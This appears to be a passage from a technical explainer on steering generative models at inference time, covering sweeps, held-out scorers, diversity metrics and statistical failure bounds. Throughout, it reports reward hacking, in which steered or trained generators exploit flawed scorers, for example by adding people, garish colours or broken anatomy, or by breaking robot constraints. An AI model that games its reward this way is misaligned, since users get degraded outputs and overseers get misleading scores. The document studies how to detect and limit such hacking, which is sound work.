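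MIRA's lead over methods that only select among candidates is also uncertain. Zhai and colleagues gave it the same running time as several of these methods and compared aesthetic results on 45 animal prompts. MIRA won 26 comparisons against Feynman-Kac steering with 16 particles and 24 against best-of-50, which is close to even. It won only 17 against DAS, a particle method. But when the reward was brightness or darkness, MIRA won at least 73% of comparisons against each method.

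### What image preference models reward

Several 2026 papers describe the flaws that image reward models encourage. Most of their evidence comes from training generators against the rewards, not from steering frozen ones. Training can push a generator further than a few nats of steering would, so the results are a better guide to which flaws to look for than to how much steering it takes to produce them.

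Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 500 steps to score well on HPSv3, a recent preference model. When a prompt asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, the trained generator added a person, and the picture still received a high HPSv3 score. They suggest that people, bright light, high contrast and sharp detail raise HPSv3 scores. The training had mixed effects on two benchmarks that test how well pictures follow prompts. It lowered the result on UniGenBench++ from 61.0 to 58.8 for short prompts, but raised the result on TIIF from 65.3 to 68.8. Whether the training looked harmful could therefore depend on the benchmark.

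Their alternative is a vision-language model that scores each picture against a weighted list of explicit rules. Training with these scores raised both results, to 62.7 and 71.6. When thirty people chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts, they picked this method's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model that scores latents directly, and found that long training against it could add objects or shift the style. They also tested scorers against four sets of human choices. HPSv3 was the most accurate, agreeing with people 74.8% of the time on average, while ImageReward agreed 65.3% of the time. Even the best scorer therefore disagreed with people on about a quarter of the pairs, and strong steering pushes the output toward images that the scorer overrates.

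Broken anatomy and geometry may be the most general problem. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on four rewards: an HPS preference model, an object detector, a model that checks pictures against prompts, and a combination of the first two. HPS produced garish colours, while the detector and the prompt checker produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All four rewards led to structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

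A second test in the paper involved no training, so it applies directly to steering. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair sharing a prompt, in which one picture had a visible structural error and the other did not. They counted how often each scorer gave the higher score to the picture without the error, counting ties as half.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
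| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| Object detector | 58% |
| HPS | 53% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 42% |
| Hong and colleagues' artefact detector | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance, and the aesthetics predictor more often gave the broken picture the higher score. The artefact detector is an ordinary vision-language model with a prompt that software refined on about 200 example images. Adding it to HPS during training raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered an aesthetics score from 0.61 to 0.55.

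### Finding the turn with a sweep

The theory explains why outputs can get worse beyond some steering strength, but that strength depends on errors that nobody has measured in advance. The practical solution is to try a range of strengths and plot the guide's score next to a score not used in the steering. Liu and colleagues tracked training this way, optimising their own reward model's score for 150 steps while monitoring PickScore, which they had kept out of the training. Both scores rose, so they saw no obvious sign of reward hacking at that stage. The same plot works for a frozen generator, with steering strength in place of training steps.

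1. Choose strengths that double each time, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 candidates, and include the unsteered model. Use the same prompts and, where possible, the same starting noise at every strength. For best-of-n, one large pool of candidates is enough for the whole sweep, since smaller values of n only need random subsets of it.

2. Pick independent measures that are unlikely to share the guide's errors. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, training with HPS also raised the aesthetics score while the match between picture and prompt got worse, so an aesthetics predictor would have missed the problem. A better set would combine a check of the prompt's content, an artefact detector, and human ratings of a sample.

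3. Rate enough outputs to see the turn. In the glitch example, the average true quality is 0.94 at n = 31 and 0.90 at n = 100. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence takes about 240 rated outputs at each strength.

4. Plot every score against the strength, and stop where the independent scores stop rising. If several strengths are equally good within the margin of error, take the weakest, which usually costs least in variety. Test at least one or two strengths beyond the apparent turn, in case the drop is noise or the curve recovers.

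5. Check the outputs at the chosen strength by comparing their guide scores with their human ratings. If the higher-scoring ones are no longer better, the strength is already at or past the threshold. Suppose the user in the dog example values the corgi on a lawn at 1, the corgi on a beach at 0.8 because its colours are garish, and the other dog at 0. The covariance between score and value is 0.12 at λ = 1 and slightly negative at λ = 3, so the best strength lies in between, at about 2.3.

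6. Look at different kinds of request separately. If one output in 100 is a glitch for some prompts, instead of one in 1,000, the best n for them is about 10, with a true quality of 0.82. Using n = 31 for every prompt would lower this to 0.71, and an average over all prompts could hide the loss.

7. Find the cause before changing the guide. If the independent scores fall from the start, the guide may be unsuitable, but adversarial gradients or a poorly estimated value function can produce the same curve. Running best-of-n with the same guide helps to separate these causes, because it uses neither gradients nor a value function. If its independent scores fall as well, the guide's own ranking is at fault.

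## Testing a steered model and stating what is guaranteed

Picking the best setting from a strength sweep inflates that setting's measured performance. Suppose ten strengths all succeed 80% of the time, and a team measures each on 100 outputs. By chance, the best of the ten will score about 86%. Whoever approves the system therefore needs a fresh test of the chosen setting. Wang, Morano and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Can Guide*, tuned the strength of each steering method on 384 requests and tested it on 3,840 others.

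### Why the guide's own score is not a test

Wang and colleagues steered an ImageNet generator in four tasks, including showing a requested class, and checked the results with both the guiding networks and outside networks not used for steering. Under universal guidance, the success rate averaged 26.9 percentage points higher when measured by the guiding networks than by the outside networks. In the class task, the outside network recognised the requested class in only 18.5% of the pictures. The same network recognised the class in 92.2% of the pictures steered by a noise-trained classifier, so the low rate was not due to the outside network.

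Scoring the results with the guide repeats the mistakes that the steering exploited, so they never show up as failures.

Steering can change a model's internal features without much effect on the picture. The generator in this study produces the internal features of a vision network, and a decoder turns them into pixels. With one method, DDNM, the features satisfied the guide but the decoded pictures hardly changed. The gap between the success rate measured by the guide and the rate measured by the outside networks averaged 72.4 percentage points over the four tasks. Testers should therefore score outputs in the form that users receive.

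### Choosing a second scorer

Coroi's PRISM study used a separate classifier for evaluation, but a separate scorer can still share the guide's errors. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. In each round, its method moves the noise predictions for every sampling step along the gradient of the guide's score, then blends them with the frozen model's own predictions to keep the picture realistic.

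The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2 as the guide. VQAScore comes from asking a vision-language model whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

| Sampling | HPS v2 (guide) | PickScore | VQAScore | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsteered image | 23.48 | 20.72 | 70.36 | 0.015 | 135 |
| Optimised, with blending | 40.75 | 23.41 | 79.20 | 0.702 | 131 |
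| Optimised, without blending | 44.49 | 23.42 | 71.42 | −0.038 | 236 |

Without blending, the guide's score is highest, but FID is much worse and ImageReward is below its starting value. PickScore is the same with and without blending, so a tester who relied on it alone would have missed the damage. PickScore and HPS v2 were both trained on people's choices between images, which may be why they agree. But ImageReward was too, so different training data does not guarantee different errors. Using several scorers, at least one of which checks the content of the prompt, is safer.

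Held-out scores also show how much of a gain is real. When CLIP guided Stable Diffusion 3, the CLIP score rose from 29.5 to 45.6, while HPS v2 and PickScore stayed flat. VQAScore rose from 83.9 to 88.6, so the pictures matched their prompts better. However, best-of-10 sampling reached a VQAScore of 87.4 with a CLIP score of only 32.0, so most of the rise in CLIP score brought little further improvement.

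### People's judgements

Zhang and colleagues also asked two people to rate 50 pictures per method from 1 to 5, again using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2 as the guide. Unsteered pictures averaged 3.00, best-of-10 averaged 3.31 and the optimised pictures averaged 3.60. Best-of-10 achieved about half of the optimised pictures' gain in human ratings, but less than a quarter of their gain in the guide's score. The human ratings put the methods in the same order as the guide's scores, which is encouraging, but two raters are too few to represent users in general.

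*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for comparing a guided generator of material structures with the frozen one. The rater did not know which generator had made which structure, software randomised the left–right order, and nobody looked at the results until every vote was in. The rater was one of the researchers, though, and may still have recognised the guided structures. Before the comparison, the researchers switched the guidance off and confirmed that the sampler reproduced the frozen generator's output exactly on all 199 structures tested. Any steered system should pass this check, because a failure means something besides the guide is changing the outputs.

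How ties are counted can change the result. If the steered output wins 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40, its win rate is 67% without the ties and 60% if each tie counts as half a win. The materials study excluded ties from its main figure but committed in advance to reporting the win rate both ways. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 400 decisive votes.

When a model replaces the human judge, the order of the two outputs can affect its choice. In *Keystone* (2026), a judge compares each pair of pictures in both orders, and the new method gets credit only if the judge picks its picture both times. A judge that always picks the first picture then gives no credit to either method. A judge that picks at random would credit each method 25% of the time, so the new method has to score above 25% to do better than chance.

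### Measuring diversity apart from fidelity

Steered outputs can all satisfy the request and still be nearly identical. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, steered a generator of small images toward those with enough red pixels. With one form of guidance, all 64 images in a batch passed, but most of the variety was gone, and the typical image was a red field with a small object.

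Not every diversity metric detects this loss. In *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, Park and Kim (2023) compared three pairs of metrics on ImageNet pictures generated with classifier guidance at scales from 0.5 to 10. Recall and their own version of it, P-recall, fell as the scale rose, but Coverage showed no clear relationship with the scale.

Recall uses spheres around generated images, whereas Coverage uses spheres around real images and counts how many contain at least one generated image. Suppose the real data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each sphere reaches to the nearest neighbour. A generator that repeatedly produces only 1.5 and 3.5 gets a Coverage of 100%, because 1.5 lies within the spheres around 1 and 2, and 3.5 within those around 3 and 4. Its recall is zero, because each generated number's nearest neighbour is an identical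 copy, so its sphere has no width.

P-recall replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded one. If dᵢ is the distance from a real image to generated image i, the real image's score is

1 − Π min(1, dᵢ/R)

where the product runs over all generated images and the radius R is the same for all of them. A real image with two generated images at half the radius scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Using a single radius also stops one outlying image from getting an enormous sphere.

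Park and Kim compared Dhariwal and Nichol's 256-pixel ImageNet generator with and without classifier guidance.

| Metric | Measures | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Fidelity | 0.681 | 0.818 |
| P-precision | Fidelity | 0.538 | 0.699 |
| Recall | Diversity | 0.688 | 0.606 |
| P-recall | Diversity | 0.732 | 0.587 |
| Coverage | Diversity | 0.876 | 0.956 |

A tester using Coverage would conclude that guidance had increased diversity. Recall and P-recall are better choices, although *CADMA* showed in tests that recall can also be too high when samples crowd together.

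For a particular product, named features may be more informative than spheres. *MADlibs* (2026) extracts features such as tempo and key from generated music, compares their distributions with those in human-made music, and checks how well the generated pieces cover extreme values and rarer categories. A set of outputs with a normal average tempo but no slow pieces would fail this check.

Another common test trains a classifier to tell generated data from real data. If the classifier succeeds, the two distributions differ, but they may still differ substantially if it fails, as *ICare-DT* (2026) shows for simulated intensive-care patients. If a is the probability that the classifier ranks a random generated record above a random real one, the distributions differ by at least 1 − √(1 − 2|a − ½|) in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.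 For a = 0.57 this lower limit is 7%, but no value of a gives an upper limit.

### Results for each kind of prompt and user

An average can hide a failure that affects only some tasks. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that control robots, using an imperfect verifier to choose among N candidate actions. In a banana-placing task, every attempt completed the task at both N = 5 and N = 50, but the share that broke a constraint rose from 40% to 80%. In a soda-handover task, no attempt broke a constraint, but completion fell from 50% to 10% between N = 5 and N = 75. The paper picked out tasks with strong effects, so these figures are not typical, but they show that completion and violations need to be reported separately for each task.

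Users also differ, as the human test of CLIPer showed, and a random test can easily miss a problem in a small group. Suppose 2% of users write in a dialect that the guide handles badly, and 3% of their outputs fail while nobody else's do. A random sample of 3,000 outputs would contain about 60 from this group, with a 16% chance that none of them would fail. Testing 100 outputs from that group alone would reduce the chance of seeing no failures to 5%.

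### What a clean test shows

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that m independent outputs all pass is (1 − p)ᵐ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

With no failures in m = 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.0998%. One failure raises it to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

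The trials must be independent. If a team draws 100 outputs for each of 30 prompts, and each prompt either always works or always fails, it has run only 30 independent trials, and finding no failures supports an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate. The judges must also notice the failures. If they miss a fifth of them, finding none in 3,000 independent trials supports a limit of about 0.125%.

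Splitting the test among groups weakens each result. With 300 clean trials in each of ten groups, the limit for any one group is 1.0%. For all ten limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must rise to about 1.8%.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the team tested. A sound statement might be: "With best-of-16, this version of the guide, and prompts sampled from June's traffic, at most 0.1% of outputs fail the written criteria, at 95% confidence." The team needs a new test if it uses a stronger setting, updates the guide, or serves a new group of users. Testing on ordinary traffic also provides little evidence about how the system behaves when people are trying to make it fail.

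Stopping the test whenever the results look good invalidates the usual calculation, but anytime-valid methods allow continuous checking. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) uses one to decide when to stop drawing answers from a language model. Sampling stops once the test certifies that the model would give one particular answer more than half the time.

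The rule works like betting at even odds that the next draw will be a particular answer. If the answer's true share is at most one half, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the rule can certify the answer once the money has grown 20-fold. A gambler who stakes half the money each time would need eight wins in a row, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 26. Singh and Chowdhury's construction limits the chance of any false certificate to α, regardless of how many different answers appear or how often someone checks. But the certificate only concerns which answer the model gives most often, and that answer can be wrong.

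### Limits that follow from the method

Some limits hold without any test of the steered model. As noted earlier, best-of-n can make no output more than n times as probable. If a share b of the base model's outputs is bad, the share after selection is therefore at most

n · b

whatever the guide does. A single test of the unsteered model can then cover many guides. If 3,000 unsteered outputs contain no failures, best-of-16 has a failure rate of at most 1.6% at the same confidence and on the same kind of prompts. A direct test of the steered system can support a much lower figure, but only for the guide it used.

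Exact tilting has a similar limit when scores lie between 0 and 1. It multiplies an output's probability by

exp(λ · r(x)) / Z

The numerator is at most e^λ, and Z, the base model's average of exp(λ · r(x)), is at least 1, so steering can make an output at most e^λ times as probable, or about 20 times at λ = 3. By the same reasoning, no output's probability can fall below e^(−λ) times its original value.

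If the scores span a wider range, λ has to be multiplied by the width of that range. The first section's example had scores from 0 to 4, so at λ = 3 the limit was e¹² ≈ 163,000, far more than was needed to raise a one-in-a-thousand glitch to 60%. The steering strength in a safety statement is therefore meaningless without the range of the scores.

The e^λ limit doesn't carry over to methods that only approximate tilting, such as gradient guidance. Repeated resampling can also exceed the best-of-n limit.

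### Penalties and violations

A finite penalty can make violations rare but can't exclude them. Suppose a violation lowers an output's score by c and all other outputs score the same. If the base model's share of violations is v, exact tilting changes the odds of a violation to

e^(−λc) · v / (1 − v)

For v = 10% and λc = 5, the odds of a violation fall from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 1,336, or 0.075% of outputs. A service that generates a million outputs a day would still produce about 750 violations a day. Doubling the penalty would reduce that to about five.

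Wang and colleagues express both kinds of rule in one formula, which multiplies an output's weight by β for each requirement the output breaks. A β between 0 and 1 is a penalty, equivalent to e^(−λc) here, while β = 0 removes violations from the target distribution. A sampler that doesn't match that distribution exactly can still produce violations.

### A final filter

A filter can give a stronger guarantee. It runs a classifier on each finished output and discards any that fail, so every released output has passed. But this guarantees only the classifier's verdict, which may be wrong.

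Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, and the classifier catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. For 10,000 outputs:

| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 100 | 9,900 |
| Rejected | 90 | 99 |
| Released | 10 | 9,801 |

The released set contains 10 bad outputs out of 9,811, or 0.10%. Wrongly rejecting good outputs mainly wastes computation. Raising the rate of wrong rejections from 1% to 10% would increase the bad share only to 0.11%, whereas halving missed bad outputs would halve it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) therefore proposes setting a small limit on how often valid proofs are rejected, then catching as many invalid proofs as possible.

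The same filter does much worse on difficult prompts. If half the outputs for a prompt are bad, 9.2% of the released ones will be bad. For such prompts, sampling again until an output passes mostly gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake, so the system should stop after a few attempts and return nothing.

The 0.10% figure also assumes that the classifier catches 90% of the bad outputs it receives. That assumption fails if the same classifier has already steered the model. In the example, bad outputs that the classifier recognises make up 0.9% of everything generated, and those it mistakes for good ones make up 0.1%. Strong steering towards outputs it classifies as good removes the first kind, which leaves about 0.1% bad outputs. Filtering with the same classifier then catches none of these, because they are the ones it can't recognise, so the rate stays at about 0.1% instead of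 falling to 0.01%.

The result can be worse if the classifier gives a score and the outputs it misses score highest. Best-of-16 would then return one of them 1.6% of the time, and the filter would pass every one. This would be worse than using neither steering nor a filter. The filter should therefore be a classifier that played no part in the steering, and its catch rate should come from tests on steered outputs.

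### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, can set a filter's threshold with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a separate classifier gives each output a suspicion score, and people have identified 99 bad outputs from the steered system. The team sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores and rejects every output that scores at or above it.

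If the next bad output comes from the same source as the 99 bad outputs, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is accepted only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the chance of this is at most 5%. In general, using the k-th lowest of m scores as the threshold limits this chance to k/(m + 1). A poor classifier still meets the limit, but only by rejecting most of the good outputs too.

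The key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new bad output and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. Changing the steering strength breaks this assumption, because stronger steering may produce bad outputs that look less suspicious. A shift in the users' prompts can also break it.

The 5% is also an average over possible sets of 99 examples, and about one set in twenty would leave a true escape rate above 9%. The guarantee covers bad outputs as a whole, so nearly all the bad outputs from one difficult prompt could escape. If 1% of outputs are bad, people would have to check about 9,900 outputs to find the 99 examples.

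Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied the same idea to text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method removes uncertain claims from an answer, using labelled examples to decide how many to remove so that the rest is correct with a chosen probability. Vaguer answers meet the guarantee more easily, so the usefulness of the remaining text needs a separate test.

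### Checks that a program can compute exactly

Some requirements need no classifier. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models, lists 37 kinds of writing constraint that code can check, including required keywords, the number of paragraphs and the first word of a response. If the code is correct, a filter for such a constraint rejects every violation.

Filtering without guidance may take many draws. If 1.7% of the unsteered model's outputs pass, each accepted output takes about 59 draws on average. But the accepted outputs follow exactly the base distribution restricted to acceptable outputs, without the distortions that guidance introduces.

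Jaiswal and Farooque's method reduces the number of attempts. They label clean training examples with the checking program and use those labels to train a small noise-aware classifier. The classifier then guides the frozen generator in the usual way. At the 1.7% pass rate, filtering alone took more than 50 times as much computation per acceptable output as guidance did. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance raised the share of pictures that passed another check from 7.2% to 60.0%. The share of small molecules that passed a filter based on drug-like properties rose from 54.3% to 96.8%.

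None of these steered shares is 100%, because the program labels the training data but plays no part in sampling. Checking each finished output with the program and resampling any that fail guarantees that every output kept passes. At a pass rate of 60%, this takes fewer than two attempts per kept output on average. Outputs can pass an exact check and still have lost their variety, as the collapse to red fields with small objects shows.

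A text sampler can also avoid openings from which a rule is hard to satisfy. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) estimates the probability that a partial text will end up satisfying the rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate along the text is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct value under a hidden Markov model. That model is much simpler than a large language model, and the proof doesn't cover any difference between the two.

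A program's exact check may also test only a proxy for the property we want. *KnitNet* (2026) designs RNA sequences with a frozen generator, checks them with a program that predicts how each one will fold, and uses the failures to repair later candidates. Passing this check guarantees the predicted fold, but the actual molecule may fold differently. Repairs also change the generator's output, so the limits derived above for best-of-n and tilting no longer apply.

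Many requirements can't be checked by a program. In an example from *ComplexIF* (2026), instructions limited a model's knowledge to early 2023 and asked it to acknowledge this. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the requested tone and included hashtags and an emoji, but presented its advice as current in June 2024. Code can find the emoji, but someone has to read the answer to notice that the acknowledgement is missing.
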